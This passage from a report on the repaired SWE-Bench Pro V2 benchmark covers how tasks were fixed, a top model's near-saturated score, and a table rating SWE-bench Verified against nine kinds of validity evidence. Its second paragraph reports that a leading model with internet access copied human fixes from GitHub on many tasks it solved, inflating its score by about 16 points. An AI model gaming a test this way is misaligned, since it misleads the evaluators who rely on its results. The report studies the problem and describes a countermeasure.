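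In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) presented a repaired version in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, fixing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. They accepted a clarified issue only after a second engineer had solved it from the new text alone. They changed or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the original set, but that is not a second estimate of how many were broken, because it includes small changes to the grading software and 15 edits that fixed no fault.

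Dan and colleagues also found that models could cheat during the test. With internet access, one leading model copied the human solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of those tasks, so 114 of its successes, or about 16 points on the full set, depended on access to the answers. The new version blocks internet access while a model works and grades each patch on a clean copy of the code.

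Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, all but four. The benchmark can still separate weaker models, but it is saturated at the top. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from remembering solutions in its training data, since the public fixes are older than the models. It is therefore unclear how much of the 99.4% comes from memory, even with fair tests.

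### Nine lenses, three claims

In this table, "untested" means the record has no direct evidence, and "not needed" means the claim doesn't depend on that kind of evidence. The entries are for SWE-bench Verified, not its successor.

| Lens | The model fixes these issues | It has general coding ability | It can do a software engineer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Supported: totals vary by only a few points in a fixed harness | Weakened: one model's score differed by 29 points between harnesses | Untested |
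| Inter-rater reliability | Untested: no agreement figure for the screeners | Untested | Untested |
| Face validity | Supported: the issues are real | Weakly supported: the tasks are real programming | Weakened: the tasks look like one part of the job |
| Content validity | Weakened: at least 82 problems have serious faults | Weakened: 12 projects, all in Python | Weakened: mostly short, clearly described repairs |
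| Convergent validity | Not needed | Untested: no correlations with other coding tests | Untested |
| Discriminant validity | Not needed: a remembered patch can still fix the issue | Weakened: scores fall when the code is disguised | Weakened: new work has no published answer to remember |
| Predictive validity | Weakened: some passing patches don't solve the issue or break other code | Untested | Weakened: maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches |
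| Hypothesis validity | Supported: screening raised scores among tasks of similar length | Untested for current models | Untested: too few long tasks |
| Consequential validity | Untested | Untested | Untested |
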